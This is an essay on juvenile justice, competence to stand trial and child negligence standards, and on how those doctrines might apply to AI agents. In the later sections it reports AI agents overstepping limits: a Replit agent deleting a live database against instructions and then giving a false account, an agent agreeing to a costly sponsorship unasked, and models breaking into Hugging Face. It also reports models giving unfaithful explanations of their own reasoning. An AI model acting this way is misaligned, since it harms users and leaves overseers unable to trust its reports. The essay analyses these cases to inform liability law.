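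A more recent survey covers laws, not actual waivers. In *Access Denied* (2017), the National Juvenile Defender Center reported that 43 states let children give up a lawyer without first speaking to one, and that 36 allowed courts to charge fees for a supposedly free lawyer. A parent who expects a bill may well urge a child to get the hearing over with. (Whether children understand what they are giving up is a further problem.)

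Having a lawyer doesn't guarantee a good defense either. Feld found that juveniles with lawyers received harsher dispositions than those without, even after he adjusted for the seriousness of the offense and the juvenile's record. Judges may appoint lawyers mainly when they already expect to order confinement, in which case the lawyers wouldn't be the cause. But some lawyers may be too overworked to defend their clients well, and some judges may feel freer to impose a severe disposition once a lawyer is present.

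### Comparing the loss with the safeguards

The cases suggest testing any system that offers lighter responsibility by working out what the accused can actually lose and then checking whether the safeguards are strong enough for that loss. The name of the proceeding and the kindness of the judge don't reduce the loss or strengthen the safeguards, and a promised benefit counts only if the accused receives it.

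| Case | What the juvenile could lose | Safeguard in dispute | Did the Court require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kent* | A five-year limit on confinement, with death possible in adult court | Hearing, lawyer's access to the file, reasons | Yes |
| *Gault* | Up to six years | Notice, lawyer, silence, cross-examination | Yes |
| *Winship* | Up to six years | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | Yes |
| *McKeiver* | Up to about five years | Jury | No |
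| *Schall* | Up to 17 days before trial | Ban on detention based on predicted crime | No |

By this test, *McKeiver* is the exception. Since 1970, adults have had a right to a jury whenever the possible sentence exceeds six months, but a juvenile can be confined for several years without a jury trial. Blackmun could defend the difference only if juvenile confinement was much less harmful than prison or the treatment made up for the missing right, and he had conceded that the treatment was often disappointing. *Schall* is easier to defend because the detention could last at most 17 days, though that is a long time for a 14-year-old who turns out to be innocent.

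Whether juveniles have a right to a jury can also change when the penalties change. In 2008 the Kansas Supreme Court held that juveniles there had this right because legislators had made the state's juvenile system so much like its adult one. A juvenile finding can also have heavier consequences later than it does at the time. In California, some findings against 16- and 17-year-olds count as "strikes" that lengthen an adult sentence years afterwards, even though no jury was available in the juvenile case.

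The test assumes that the accused has something to lose, which is true of a boy but far from clear for an AI agent. For the 16-year-old who deleted the bicycle shop's records, the protections it requires depend on the stage of the case. If the shop, his parents and a probation officer agree that he will repair the damage and no one can lock him up, an informal meeting is probably enough. If a judge could confine him, he needs at least what *Gault* and *Winship* require, and by the logic of those cases he should have a jury once the possible confinement exceeds six months. If the prosecutor asks to transfer him to adult court, he needs a full hearing first, because if he lost he would also lose the lighter penalties that justified the informality.

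## Checking whether the accused can take part in the case

The rights the Supreme Court recognized in *Gault* do little for a child who can't use them. A lawyer needs a client who can say what happened, and a right to silence helps only someone who understands why silence might be wise. Courts therefore also check the accused's adjudicative competence, which is the ability to take part in the case.

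### The test in *Dusky v. United States*

The test comes from the case of a man named Dusky. According to the University of Virginia's *Dusky v. United States*, an assessment found that he had schizophrenia and could not properly understand the proceedings or adequately help his lawyer. The trial judge found him competent anyway, and a jury convicted him.

In *Dusky v. United States* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Dusky's conviction. It held that a defendant must be able to consult his lawyer "with a reasonable degree of rational understanding" and have both a factual and a rational understanding of the case against him. Knowing where he is and remembering some events is not enough. For example, a defendant who can explain what a jury does has some factual understanding, but he lacks rational understanding if he believes that his own jurors are angels sent to free him.

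The test is about the defendant's present ability. The justices ordered a new hearing because they doubted that anyone could determine what Dusky's state of mind had been more than a year earlier. Culpability, by contrast, depends on the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crime.

Robert Wilson's case shows that someone can be fully to blame for a crime but unfit for trial. In October 1964, two men stole a car at gunpoint in Washington, D.C., and robbed a pharmacy. During the police chase the car hit a tree, killing one man and leaving Wilson unconscious for three weeks. He permanently lost his memory of the robberies. Nothing suggested he was mentally ill that evening, so if he was guilty, he was fully to blame. But *Robert Wilson, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1968), a D.C. Circuit decision, recounts that a court at first found him incompetent and sent him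 to a hospital for 14 months.

A Virginia jury convicted Daryl Atkins of abducting, robbing and murdering a man, after a trial at which he testified. A psychologist had measured his IQ at 59. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. It accepted that they are often competent to stand trial, but held that their weaker reasoning and impulse control make them less to blame. The justices also worried that such defendants may confess to crimes they didn't commit, give their lawyers less help and make poor witnesses. A defendant can therefore pass the *Dusky* test for competence and still be bad at defending himself.

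### The MacArthur study

Before 2003, researchers had little good evidence on how many young people would fail the test. *Juveniles' Competence to Stand Trial* (Grisso, Steinberg and colleagues, 2003) compared 927 youths aged 11 to 17 with 466 young adults aged 18 to 24 in Los Angeles, Philadelphia, northern Florida and Virginia. About half of each group were in detention or jail. The others lived in similar neighborhoods and faced no charges.

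The main instrument was the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool–Criminal Adjudication, or MacCAT-CA, a 22-item structured interview. The interviewer describes an imaginary crime and asks what the people in a courtroom do, which of two facts would help the defense more, and how the legal system would treat the participant's own case. These questions produce separate scores for understanding, reasoning and appreciation. A score counted as significantly impaired if it was at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average for adult defendants whom the test's designers presumed to be competent.

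Thirty percent of those aged 11 to 13 and 19 percent of those aged 14 to 15 were significantly impaired in understanding, reasoning or both. The rate among 16- and 17-year-olds was 12 percent, the same as among the young adults. This fits the evidence that reasoning reaches adult levels at about 16.

Intelligence mattered as much as age. Among 11- to 13-year-olds, more than half of those with an IQ between 60 and 74 were significantly impaired, as were more than a third of those with an IQ between 75 and 89. About two-thirds of those aged 15 and under in detention had an IQ below 90. Previous experience of the courts made no difference to how well young people understood the process.

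A second instrument asked what a character in a story should do. About half of the 11- to 13-year-olds said that a suspect questioned by police should confess, compared with a fifth of the young adults. Seventy-four percent of the youngest group favored accepting a plea offer that required testimony against others, compared with 50 percent of the adults. When the interviewer said that friends advised the opposite, adults who had favored confessing were more likely than youths to switch to silence, which was the less risky choice.

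Grisso and colleagues treat the answers as signs of compliance with authority and immature judgment. This interpretation is more convincing for the confessions than for the plea decisions, since accepting a good plea offer can be sensible. The youngest participants also recognized fewer risks than the adults, but the difference was small (an average of 3.0 against 3.3).

### What the 30 percent figure means

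The study's results don't show that 30 percent of children aged 11 to 13 are legally incompetent. The law has no cutoff score, and the interview doesn't test whether defendants can help a lawyer reconstruct events or behave properly in court.

The cutoff also catches many people whom a court would readily try. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 7 percent of scores are more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average. The rule counts impairment on either of two scales, so a figure near 12 percent is unsurprising for ordinary adults. Courts surely don't find one young adult in eight incompetent. If they applied the same practical standard to 12-year-olds, they would find fewer than 30 percent incompetent, though still a larger share than among adults.

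The test may also be slightly unfair to adolescents. *The use of the MacCAT-CA with adolescents* (2009) reanalyzed the same data and found that five items worked differently for 11- to 15-year-olds than for adults. Some, such as a question about juries, were harder for adolescents than for adults with the same underlying ability.

The sample probably also made the problem look smaller because the researchers excluded people with an IQ below 60 and detention staff screened out some youths with serious mental illness. *The Performance of Incarcerated Juveniles on the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool-Criminal Adjudication* (Ficke, Hart and Deardorff, 2006) reports deficits relative to adult norms at every age in a sample of 247 detained youths aged 9 to 18, with no one excluded for low IQ. A judge therefore shouldn't assume that a detained 17-year-old is competent just because 17-year-olds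 in general do as well as adults.

### How an evaluator assesses one child

In 2005, a boy named Dante H. and two friends broke windows at a California elementary school and took food from the gymnasium. They confessed at the scene, and prosecutors charged Dante with burglary. A court-appointed psychologist, Lisa Perrine, interviewed him when he was 11. He got mostly As and Bs, and a second psychologist measured his IQ at 102. The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Timothy J. v. Superior Court* (2007) records many of his answers, which show what an evaluator looks for at each step.

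**Understanding.** Dante knew that burglary meant breaking in somewhere and that a felony was more serious than a misdemeanor. He thought he might do community service at his church if he lost. But he didn't know what the people in a courtroom did, apart from witnesses.

An evaluator also has to check whether a child who uses a correct phrase understands it. *The Role of Community-Based Supportive Services in Remediating Juvenile Adjudicative Competence* (Riggs Romaine, Williamson-Butler and colleagues, 2025) quotes a report on a youth who seemed to repeat parts of what he had just heard. After the evaluator explained plea bargains, the youth talked about a "peer bargain". Asking a child to explain an idea in his own words, or to apply it to a new example, is a better test than asking for a definition.

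To assess reasoning, the evaluator asks the child to compare options and choose one for a reason. Dante put his chance of being found not guilty at "zero out of 100". He didn't know which rights he would give up by taking a plea bargain, or what to do if he disagreed with his lawyer. He expected to help the lawyer by trusting him.

**Appreciation** requires the child to apply the general facts to his own future. The second psychologist, Daniel Edwards, thought Dante had little or no concept of the future, so a long period of supervision meant nothing to him. This step is the hardest to score. In the MacArthur study, most participants with "impaired" appreciation couldn't explain their answers but had no distorted beliefs, so the researchers left that scale out of their main figures.

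The evaluator then has to explain what caused the deficits. In adults, they usually come from mental illness or an intellectual disability. Perrine diagnosed an adjustment disorder, which the judge found unsubstantiated, and both psychologists attributed Dante's deficits mainly to his age.

### Whether immaturity alone is enough

The juvenile court rejected Dante's claim because he had not proved a mental disorder or developmental disability. The appeals court reversed that decision. The *Dusky* test concerns what a defendant can do and doesn't mention any disorder. The judges wrote that nobody would try a three-year-old, and they saw no important difference between a disabled adult who functions like an 11-year-old and an ordinary 11-year-old.

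The state's lawyers replied that Dante should rely on California's infancy defense instead. The judges answered that the defense depends on whether a child knew the act was wrong when he did it, while competence depends on whether he can follow the case now. Dante might have known that breaking into a school was wrong and still been unable to follow his case.

The judges added that they did not hold that age alone could make a child incompetent. A lawyer has to show that the particular child's immaturity leaves him unable to do what *Dusky* requires. California has since written the principle into its statute, and a San Diego Superior Court policy (2025) lists "developmental immaturity" beside mental illness and disability. Other states still disagree about whether developmental immaturity counts.

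The argument from *Dusky* is hard to rebut in principle, because a trial is no fairer to a confused child when his confusion is normal for his age. The better objection is the practical one that a court can treat a defendant with psychosis and resume the case when he recovers, but an immature child has never been competent, so there is nothing to restore. Prosecutors fear that a dangerous 12-year-old would escape any response, and the Supreme Court has held that a state may not confine an incompetent adult indefinitely while it waits for him to become competent.

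Grisso and colleagues propose a lower standard for juvenile court. A child who can't follow a murder trial in adult court might still understand why he is in front of a juvenile judge and talk sensibly with his lawyer. They would accept the lower standard only if the juvenile court's power over the child ends at adulthood, because only then are the stakes lower. This condition is probably too weak. Gerald Gault's case met it, and he still faced up to six years in an institution. A lower standard is easier to defend for a child who faces probation than for one who could be locked up until 21.

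### Whether teaching or time can help

Some deficits are only gaps in knowledge, and an evaluator can test for this by explaining what a prosecutor does and asking again later. In *Teaching adolescents and adults about adjudicative proceedings*, Viljoen, Odgers and colleagues compared the MacArthur participants' scores before and after teaching. Participants aged 13 and under, who most needed the teaching, were less likely to improve than older ones. Those with higher IQs were more likely to improve.

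Training may also raise young people's scores without making them competent. Ficke and colleagues describe an earlier study of 11- to 16-year-olds in which scores rose significantly after training, but only 11 percent of participants reached the level the study's author considered competent.

Waiting doesn't reliably make a youth competent to stand trial. Riggs Romaine and colleagues followed 73 Massachusetts youths whom evaluators had found incompetent. None received teaching aimed at competence, though many got ordinary mental health treatment or help at school. At their last evaluation, 22 were competent and 51 were not. Those who became competent had an average IQ of 92, compared with 71 for the others, but were no older. Evaluators also more often described them as having moved to a safer or more stable home.

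Youths who remained incompetent had waited longer between their first and last evaluations than those who became competent, an average of 80 weeks compared with 54. This difference could appear even if everyone slowly improved, because evaluators stop assessing youths once they find them competent and keep reassessing the others. But a court that postpones a case for a year and expects the child to become competent in that time may well be disappointed, especially if the child has a low IQ.

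### What an AI agent would need

Nobody can put an AI agent on trial, so no court has to decide whether one is competent to stand trial. But investigators may want to rely on an agent's account of what it did, and if a legislature gave agents duties, someone would have to decide whether an agent could answer an accusation. By analogy with *Dusky*, the agent would need to have access to a record of the act, understand the charge and explain its own reasons reliably.

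The record is the easiest to supply. After the agent at the bicycle shop finishes its task, a new session of the same model may contain no trace of the intrusion. This resembles Robert Wilson's amnesia. In *United States v. Swanson* (1978), a federal appeals court noted that every court to consider the question had refused to treat amnesia as an automatic bar to trial.

Wilson eventually stood trial, and a judge convicted him. The D.C. Circuit then told the trial court to check whether the amnesia had made the trial unfair. Among other things, the court had to consider how far Wilson could help his lawyer, whether other evidence could reconstruct the events and any possible alibi, whether the prosecution had helped with that reconstruction, and how strong the prosecution's case was. If there was a substantial possibility that his memory would have supplied a defense, the court had to presume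 that it would have.

A complete log could make an agent's case easier than Wilson's, because it would list every command. But one judge in the case, Harold Leventhal, mentioned that Wilson might have testified that his dead companion had forced him to take part, a defense that outside evidence might never reveal. A log of the shop's agent might show that it deleted the customer records but not why. An investigator could paste the log into a new session and ask for the reason, but the model would then be interpreting a document, much as Wilson would be if he read the police report and guessed at his own motives.

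### How accurately models explain themselves

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, gives reasons to distrust even an explanation from the session that acted. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favored a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. In the other cases, the reasoning left out something that had apparently decided the answer.

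In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with its internal activity. One internal pathway roughly estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it incorrectly said it had carried the one, as schoolchildren learn to do.

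Models can describe some of their own tendencies accurately. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) that a model trained to choose risky gambles described itself as risk-seeking, although its training examples contained no such description. But a model may be able to describe a general tendency without being able to explain a particular act, just as a teenager may know he is impulsive without knowing why he hit someone.

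Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the most relevant experiments. Lindsey artificially activated a model's internal pattern for a concept, then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept only about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions. But it almost never reported a concept when Lindsey hadn't activated one, so it had some real access to its internal states.

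In a related test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also activated the pattern for "bread" at a point before the inserted word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it, so an investigator who relied on that answer would have obtained a false confession.

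These percentages may not describe current models, because developers have since released much stronger ones and the most capable models did best in Lindsey's tests. People misreport their reasons too, and *Dusky* doesn't require perfect self-knowledge. But judges and jurors have long experience of how people lie, forget and make excuses, and little of a witness that can give a sincere-sounding explanation of a calculation it never performed.

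### Why fluent legal answers are not enough

A current model could probably answer most MacCAT-CA questions about courtroom roles and useful evidence better than the average adult. A child who can explain a plea bargain in his own words has usually understood it, so a good answer is fair evidence of his competence. But a model has learned from a vast amount of legal writing and can explain an idea well whether or not it can apply it to its own case. The youth who said "peer bargain" showed his misunderstanding by getting the words wrong, which a model will rarely do.

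Appreciation is also difficult to define for an agent. A boy who takes a plea offer has to imagine months away from home, but it is unclear what an agent would stand to lose. If it wrote that it was afraid of prison, the statement would be fluent but would show that it poorly understood its situation.

An AI agent's fluent account of its own actions can be misleading. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted a live database, despite instructions not to change anything. When asked why, it said that it had "panicked". It also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he then restored it. The claim about the data was easy to check, but nothing in the conversation could show whether "panicked" described something that happened inside the system or was just what a person would say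 after such a mistake.

An evaluator could learn more by showing the same log to several fresh sessions of the agent and suggesting a different motive in each. If the agent agrees every time, its account is about as reliable as the confession of a 12-year-old who thinks agreeing with the police will let them go home. A consistent answer would be better evidence but not proof, since a model can repeat the same wrong explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, might say each time that it added two numbers by carrying the one, even though it used a different method.

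## Setting a standard of care for children and for AI agents

A court hearing a negligence claim compares what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done, often without needing his account of his motives. It expects an adult to act with ordinary knowledge and foresight, even if he is slow or inexperienced, but it holds children to a less demanding standard.

### The reasonable child standard

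American courts take much of their wording from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law whose sections judges may adopt or ignore. *Reassessing the Negligence Standard of Care for Minors* (Forell, 1985) quotes the Second Restatement of 1965, which compares a child with a reasonable person "of like age, intelligence, and experience". The Third Restatement of 2010 keeps this comparison but adds that a child under five can't be negligent.

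The standard of care for children depends partly on the individual child and partly on children in general. Perrochet and Colella (1993) explain in *What a Difference a Day Makes* that a court first asks whether the child knew enough to appreciate the risk. If so, it asks whether a similar child would have taken more care.

Justice Petersen (2021), in *Donovan v. Sutton*, applied the standard to a 9-year-old beginner on an easy ski run in Utah. The girl was going about five miles an hour with her skis in a wedge, the position beginners use to slow down. She lost the wedge, sped up and hit a woman who had stopped to take a photograph. The girl had shouted a warning and tried to get back into the wedge, and the court found no evidence that she had been careless. (Her age may not have decided the case. A Utah appeals court had cleared another skier after an inadvertent fall in 1998.)

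The standard of care makes allowance for a boy who learns more slowly than his classmates. But according to a comment in the Second Restatement, "intelligence" does not include judgment, so the standard makes no allowance for a boy who is merely rasher than others his age. *Miller*, by contrast, requires a sentencing judge to consider a young offender's impetuosity. A few courts have counted weak self-control in favor of very young children.

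The child standard began largely as a way to protect injured children. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, an injured person who had been even slightly careless could lose the whole claim. Forell traces the standard's spread to the early twentieth century, when motor traffic was injuring more and more children as they crossed streets or rode bicycles. Most courts then extended the standard to children who had injured someone else, without explaining why.

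### Children too young to be negligent

The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, reported that Utah's highest court adopted the Third Restatement's minimum age of five in 2016. A boy of four years and nine months had thrown a rubber dolphin at his babysitter. She had previously had a cornea transplant, and the blow blinded her in that eye. According to the opinion in *Nielsen v. Bell*, published on FindLaw, she sued the boy for negligence and his parents for poor supervision, but conceded that she had no evidence against the parents.

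The court reasoned that children under five can seldom foresee harm or control their impulses, so few deserve blame and the threat of a lawsuit would deter hardly any. A trial would also come years later, when the child could no longer recall his earlier state of mind. The judges accepted that some 4-year-olds are more mature than some 5-year-olds, but thought these exceptions too rare to justify individual hearings.

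Most states have a minimum age for negligence, which ranges from four to seven. About a dozen follow the Illinois rule, which applies the infancy defense's age bands (divided at seven and fourteen) to negligence. Other states follow the Massachusetts rule and look at each child's knowledge and experience.

Perrochet and Colella prefer the individual approach and invent a case to show why. Two kindergartners set a tree house on fire with a lighter and a can of hairspray, and both sue the manufacturer over their burns. The younger girl is a day or so short of her fifth birthday. She taught the other girl the trick, had already started a small fire with it and had been told never to play with fire again. With a cutoff at five, a jury could reduce the older girl's damages for carelessness but not those of the girl who taught her.

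The Utah court voted 4–1, Courthouse News reported. Associate Chief Justice Lee dissented in *Nielsen ex rel. C.N. v. Wade ex rel. B.B* (another title for the same case). He called the capacity of young children a question for psychology and complained that judges had answered it by speculation. In his reading of the research, planning and impulse control begin to develop at about three, and most children have them by eight. He would have exempted children under three, presumed that those from three to seven can't be negligent, and let a plaintiff overcome the presumption with expert testimony. Under that rule, the babysitter could have tried to prove that this boy understood the consequences of throwing a toy at someone's face.

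Lee's proposal protects more children than the majority's rule, because 5-, 6- and 7-year-olds would also start with a presumption in their favor. But it requires an expert to work out, years afterwards, what one 4-year-old could foresee and control, and psychologists can rarely draw such conclusions about an individual from research on groups. Lee answered that if the evidence is too weak, the presumption stands and the child wins. In that case, his hearings would probably change few results. His better argument was that the majority considered only what the child deserved, although negligence law also aims to compensate injured people.

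### Motorboats, snowmobiles and deer rifles

The adult-activities exception puts the interests of injured people first by holding a child to the adult standard when the child does something dangerous that adults normally do.

The leading case is *Dellwo v. Pearson*, decided in Minnesota in 1961. A 12-year-old was driving an outboard motorboat when the propeller caught a woman's fishing line. Her reel hit the side of her own boat and broke apart, and a piece flew into her glasses and injured her eye. The court ruled that a minor who operates a car, airplane or powerboat must take the same care as an adult. Justice Loevinger explained that people who see children playing with balls or tricycles can expect some carelessness, but people facing an approaching car or powerboat can't tell how old the driver is, and usually could do little to protect themselves even if they knew.

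In *Robinson v. Lindsay* (1979), the Washington Supreme Court held an experienced 13-year-old snowmobile driver to the adult standard of care. The court asked whether the activity was "inherently dangerous" rather than whether adults normally do it. It wanted to protect "the need of children to be children" while discouraging them from dangerous activities.

The Arkansas Supreme Court refused to apply the exception in *Purtle v. Shelton* (1971), where a 16-year-old deer hunter had injured a companion with a high-powered rifle. The judges had no doubt that deer hunting is dangerous, but they couldn't call hunting an adult activity because children in Arkansas commonly hunted small game from the age of six or eight. They also reasoned that if the adult standard applied to a deer rifle, they would have to explain why it did not apply to a 6-year-old shooting at tin cans, or to a baseball bat.

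Each test that courts use has an awkward result:

- **Whether adults normally do it.** The Second Restatement asks this and also whether the activity requires "adult qualifications". The answer depends on local habits, as in *Purtle*, though a bullet is no less dangerous where many children hunt.
- **Whether it requires a license.** An Illinois court held a 13-year-old truck driver to the adult standard because he was too young for a license. The licensing law assumed that 13-year-olds can't drive with enough care, and the court then required that care of him.
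- **Whether it is dangerous.** This fits the purpose best, but danger depends on the circumstances. An expert driving down an empty suburban road at dawn endangers fewer people than a cyclist speeding along a busy sidewalk.

Forell found that, in practice, the standard courts applied to children depended on whether the activity involved an engine. Courts applied the adult standard to cars, tractors, go-carts and minibikes, and the child standard to guns. A New Mexico court approved the child standard for a 16-year-old who had shot a girl in the head while showing her how to play Russian roulette. The only exception Forell found to this pattern was a New York case that held an 11-year-old golfer to the adult standard.

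### Binchy's criticism

Binchy (1985), in *The Adult Activities Doctrine in Negligence Law*, would abandon the exception. His main objection is that it makes some children liable for failing to do what they were unable to do, since getting into a car doesn't make a child more mature. Binchy suggests that if driving needs an adult's maturity, the state should raise the driving age.

He also thinks the exception is rarely needed. Almost every teenager knows that cars are dangerous, so a careless teenage driver will usually fail the child standard too. And he rejects the claim that other drivers are entitled to expect adult care from everyone on the road. In 1983 teenagers made up 7.4 percent of Minnesota's licensed drivers but were involved in 13.2 percent of its crashes, and most people know that young drivers are more likely to crash.

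This last point doesn't answer Loevinger, who relied on the fact that other people can't protect themselves. Binchy replies that they can't protect themselves from children's games either, because nobody can guard against a neighbor's slingshot or a marble on the floor. That is true, but a car can kill several people at once, which is a reason to treat it differently from a marble.

Forell agrees with Binchy that courts have no principled reason to treat guns differently from cars, but she would extend the adult standard. She would keep the child standard for carefree activities that are unlikely to hurt anyone, and require adult care for everything that could seriously injure others, including shooting. I find her rule easier to defend than the current one. It is still unfair to a 12-year-old who did his best, but under Binchy's rule the person he injured, who did nothing wrong, might go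 uncompensated.

### Who pays when the child was not negligent

If no one was negligent, the injured person usually bears the loss. Utah's babysitter recovered nothing from the boy or his parents. At common law, parents don't have to pay for a child's wrongs just because they are the parents. (Statutes such as California's are an exception.)

But parents can be liable for their own negligence. Under the Second Restatement's rule on supervision, a parent must take reasonable care to control a child if the parent is able to and knows, or should know, that it is necessary. Utah's court has not decided whether to adopt this rule. In the skiing case it cleared the girl's father, who had arranged lessons for her, chosen a beginners' run and skied backwards in front of her to watch her.

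A parent can also be negligent by giving a child access to something dangerous. Binchy notes that courts have held parents liable for lending a car to a child they had reason to think incompetent, and for leaving guns within easy reach. In the car cases, some courts require proof that the child drove negligently, while others ask only whether the child was incompetent. Binchy prefers the second approach because the parent's liability then doesn't depend on whether the child is held to the adult or the child standard.

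A child's immaturity therefore weakens the claim against the child but strengthens the claim against whoever gave the child the keys.

### The choices for AI agents

An AI agent has no legal duties of its own, so a court can't find it negligent in the ordinary sense. But the court still has to decide when a company should pay for what its agent did. It could examine the care the company took, the product's design or the agent's conduct.

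In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that the important question is whether the developer behaved reasonably in releasing a model that might act dangerously, not whether the model itself behaved reasonably. Suppose a user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, the model wrongly answers yes, and the user is poisoned. The model looks negligent if it made up the answer, but careful if it found the answer in a bad database that the developer supplied. The user is just as sick either way, and Ramakrishnan thinks it absurd that the developer should escape liability because the model had good reason to trust the database.

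The disadvantage of negligence law is that it protects some interests poorly. Someone who loses money but suffers no injury or property damage usually can't recover from a careless stranger. So if a model defrauds someone to keep its user's business profitable, the victim may have no negligence claim against the developer, however little the developer tested the model. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the developer's duty to cases where a model does something that closely resembles a serious human wrong. In those cases, and when a model plainly fails to perform as safely as people may expect, a jury could also hear the claim without further proof of what the developer did wrong.

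The second possibility is to apply product law. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI mostly resembles traditional products and needs only specific adjustments to existing law. One proposal is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a bolt missing from a new car. This would help victims, because a manufacturer is normally liable for such a defect even if it was careful.

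But Ramakrishnan points out that product law covers only what a company sells or distributes, and focuses on what buyers expect. It would be a poor fit for the case of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, because the models were experimental and the victim was not a customer.

A court could instead compare the agent's conduct with someone else's, and make the company pay if the agent fell short. The comparison could be with any of these:

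To set a standard of care for an AI system, scholars including Mihailis Diamantis have proposed comparing its error rate with that of people doing the same job. This works reasonably well for a system with one task, such as driving. Ramakrishnan doubts that it would work for general-purpose agents. If an assistant that runs an entire house burns it down, it is hard to say which humans have the same job.

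The law professor Ryan Abbott argues that once AI is safer than people and practical to use in their place, it should set the standard of care, even for humans. But it is unclear which systems an AI agent should be compared with. They could be agents built on the same kind of model, agents with the same computing power or agents doing the same work. The comparison can also become circular. If nearly all doctors use one diagnostic model, their error rate will be almost the same as the model's, and the model can never fall below the standard.

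Professionals must show the skill of their profession, partly because they present themselves as having it. Binchy thought professionals were a poor analogy for children, since an 11-year-old golfer doesn't claim an adult's skill. The analogy suits AI agents much better, because companies advertise them as programmers or research assistants. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies malpractice law in this way to cases where people act on an AI system's advice.

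Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which requires developers to build agents that check the limits of their instructions, are open about what they don't know, confirm important steps and keep a log. One of Yao's cases shows why confirmation matters. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000.

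### A $200 check and a $50,000 flood

Suppose an AI agent manages the heating in an apartment building. The boiler shuts down one night, and the agent can either restart it right away or first pay a technician $200 to inspect it. According to the manual, restarting without an inspection has a 1 percent chance of bursting a pipe. A burst pipe would flood the shop downstairs and destroy $50,000 worth of stock. The agent restarts the boiler without an inspection, and the pipe bursts.

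Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for such cases in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Here P × L is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500, and B is $200, so the precaution is worth its cost. The same is true whenever the probability is above $200 ÷ $50,000, or 0.4 percent.

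| Standard | What the court asks | Was it negligent to skip the inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| 12-year-old child | Would a similar 12-year-old have recognized the risk? | Probably not |
| Adult | Would a reasonable adult have spent $200 to avoid an expected loss of $500? | Yes |
| Comparable system | Do similar agents call the technician? | Only if most of them do |
| Expert | Would a competent heating engineer have inspected the boiler first? | Yes, even without the manual |

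A 12-year-old who was home alone and pressed the restart button would probably win under the child standard, because few children read boiler manuals. She might lose if her father had shown her the warning the week before. A court could also treat running a boiler as an adult activity and find her negligent without considering what she knew, though courts have rarely extended this exception beyond vehicles.

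Under the adult standard, the company pays the full $50,000, not the $500. Over 1,000 such restarts, inspections would cost $200,000 and prevent about ten floods costing $500,000 in total, so a company that must pay for the floods will save money by paying for the inspections.

The comparable-system standard gives the strangest result. If most heating agents on the market skip the inspection, then under this standard this one has done nothing wrong by skipping it, although the inspection is clearly worth the money. Courts don't treat common practice as a complete defense for human industries. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found a tugboat company at fault for not equipping its tugs with working radios, although tug owners did not generally supply them.

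A court that examined the company's care would ask whether the company knew or should have known about the 1 percent risk, and why it didn't program the agent to call a technician. The court would usually reach the same result as under the adult standard, but more easily, because it would not need to decide what kind of actor the agent resembles.

The kind of loss also matters. Negligence law covers property damage such as flooded stock. But if the agent had instead failed to spend $200 checking a financial report, and a stranger had lost $50,000 by relying on the report, the stranger would often recover nothing under any of these standards.

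### Whether AI agents should get a child's leniency

None of the sources cited here proposes a child standard for AI agents, or an adult-activities exception to one. The comparison is still useful because AI agents, like children, can have less judgment than their tasks require.

The adult-activities exception seems to describe many uses of AI. A company has an agent with uneven judgment do something adults normally do, where its mistakes can hurt strangers. Loevinger's reasoning also applies to agents. Someone who receives an email from an agent may not know that no human wrote it, and the owner of the flooded shop couldn't have protected his stock even if he had known what was running the boiler.

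Binchy's main objection to the exception is that it is unfair to make a 12-year-old pay for lacking an adult's judgment. This objection largely does not apply to AI agents, because the company pays rather than the agent, and the company could have tested the agent, limited what it may do or hired a technician.

Leniency also serves a purpose for children that it doesn't serve for AI agents. Children have to practice making decisions to become competent adults, and their neighbors tolerate some broken windows because they were once children too. An agent can improve without being excused from liability. Courts first adopted the child standard to protect children who sued for their own injuries, and agents don't need that protection because they don't bring such suits.

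A lower standard for less capable agents would reward companies for using them. In the boiler example, a company that was excused because its agent was immature would save $200,000 over 1,000 restarts, while the building's neighbors lost $500,000. An agent that understood the manual would expose the company to more liability, so the company would have a reason to buy the worse one. A lower standard for children doesn't create this incentive, because parents can't choose a less mature child to save money.

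The best argument for leniency is that new technology may benefit people who never pay for it. If developers had to pay for every accident but collected only part of the benefit, they might hold back useful systems. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly for this reason. But a court can weigh those benefits when it decides how much care to require of a developer, without treating the agent as a child. The benefits also don't explain why the least capable agents should get the most leniency.

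The child standard is also hard to apply to AI agents in practice because they have no equivalent of age. A court can compare a 9-year-old skier with millions of other 9-year-olds, since children develop abilities in roughly the same order. An AI agent may write excellent legal prose and still delete the wrong database, so it is unclear what "an agent of like capacity" would mean.

The rules on entrusting a car to a child are a better model for AI. They take capacity into account but make the person in charge more responsible when it is low. A company that let an agent run boilers after seeing it ignore safety warnings would be much like a parent who lent a car to a child known to drive badly. These rules help less when a well-tested agent fails in a way nobody had reason to expect. The company may have been careful, and the shop owner would need something like Herbosch's manufacturing defect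 or Ramakrishnan's rule on malfunctions to recover anything.

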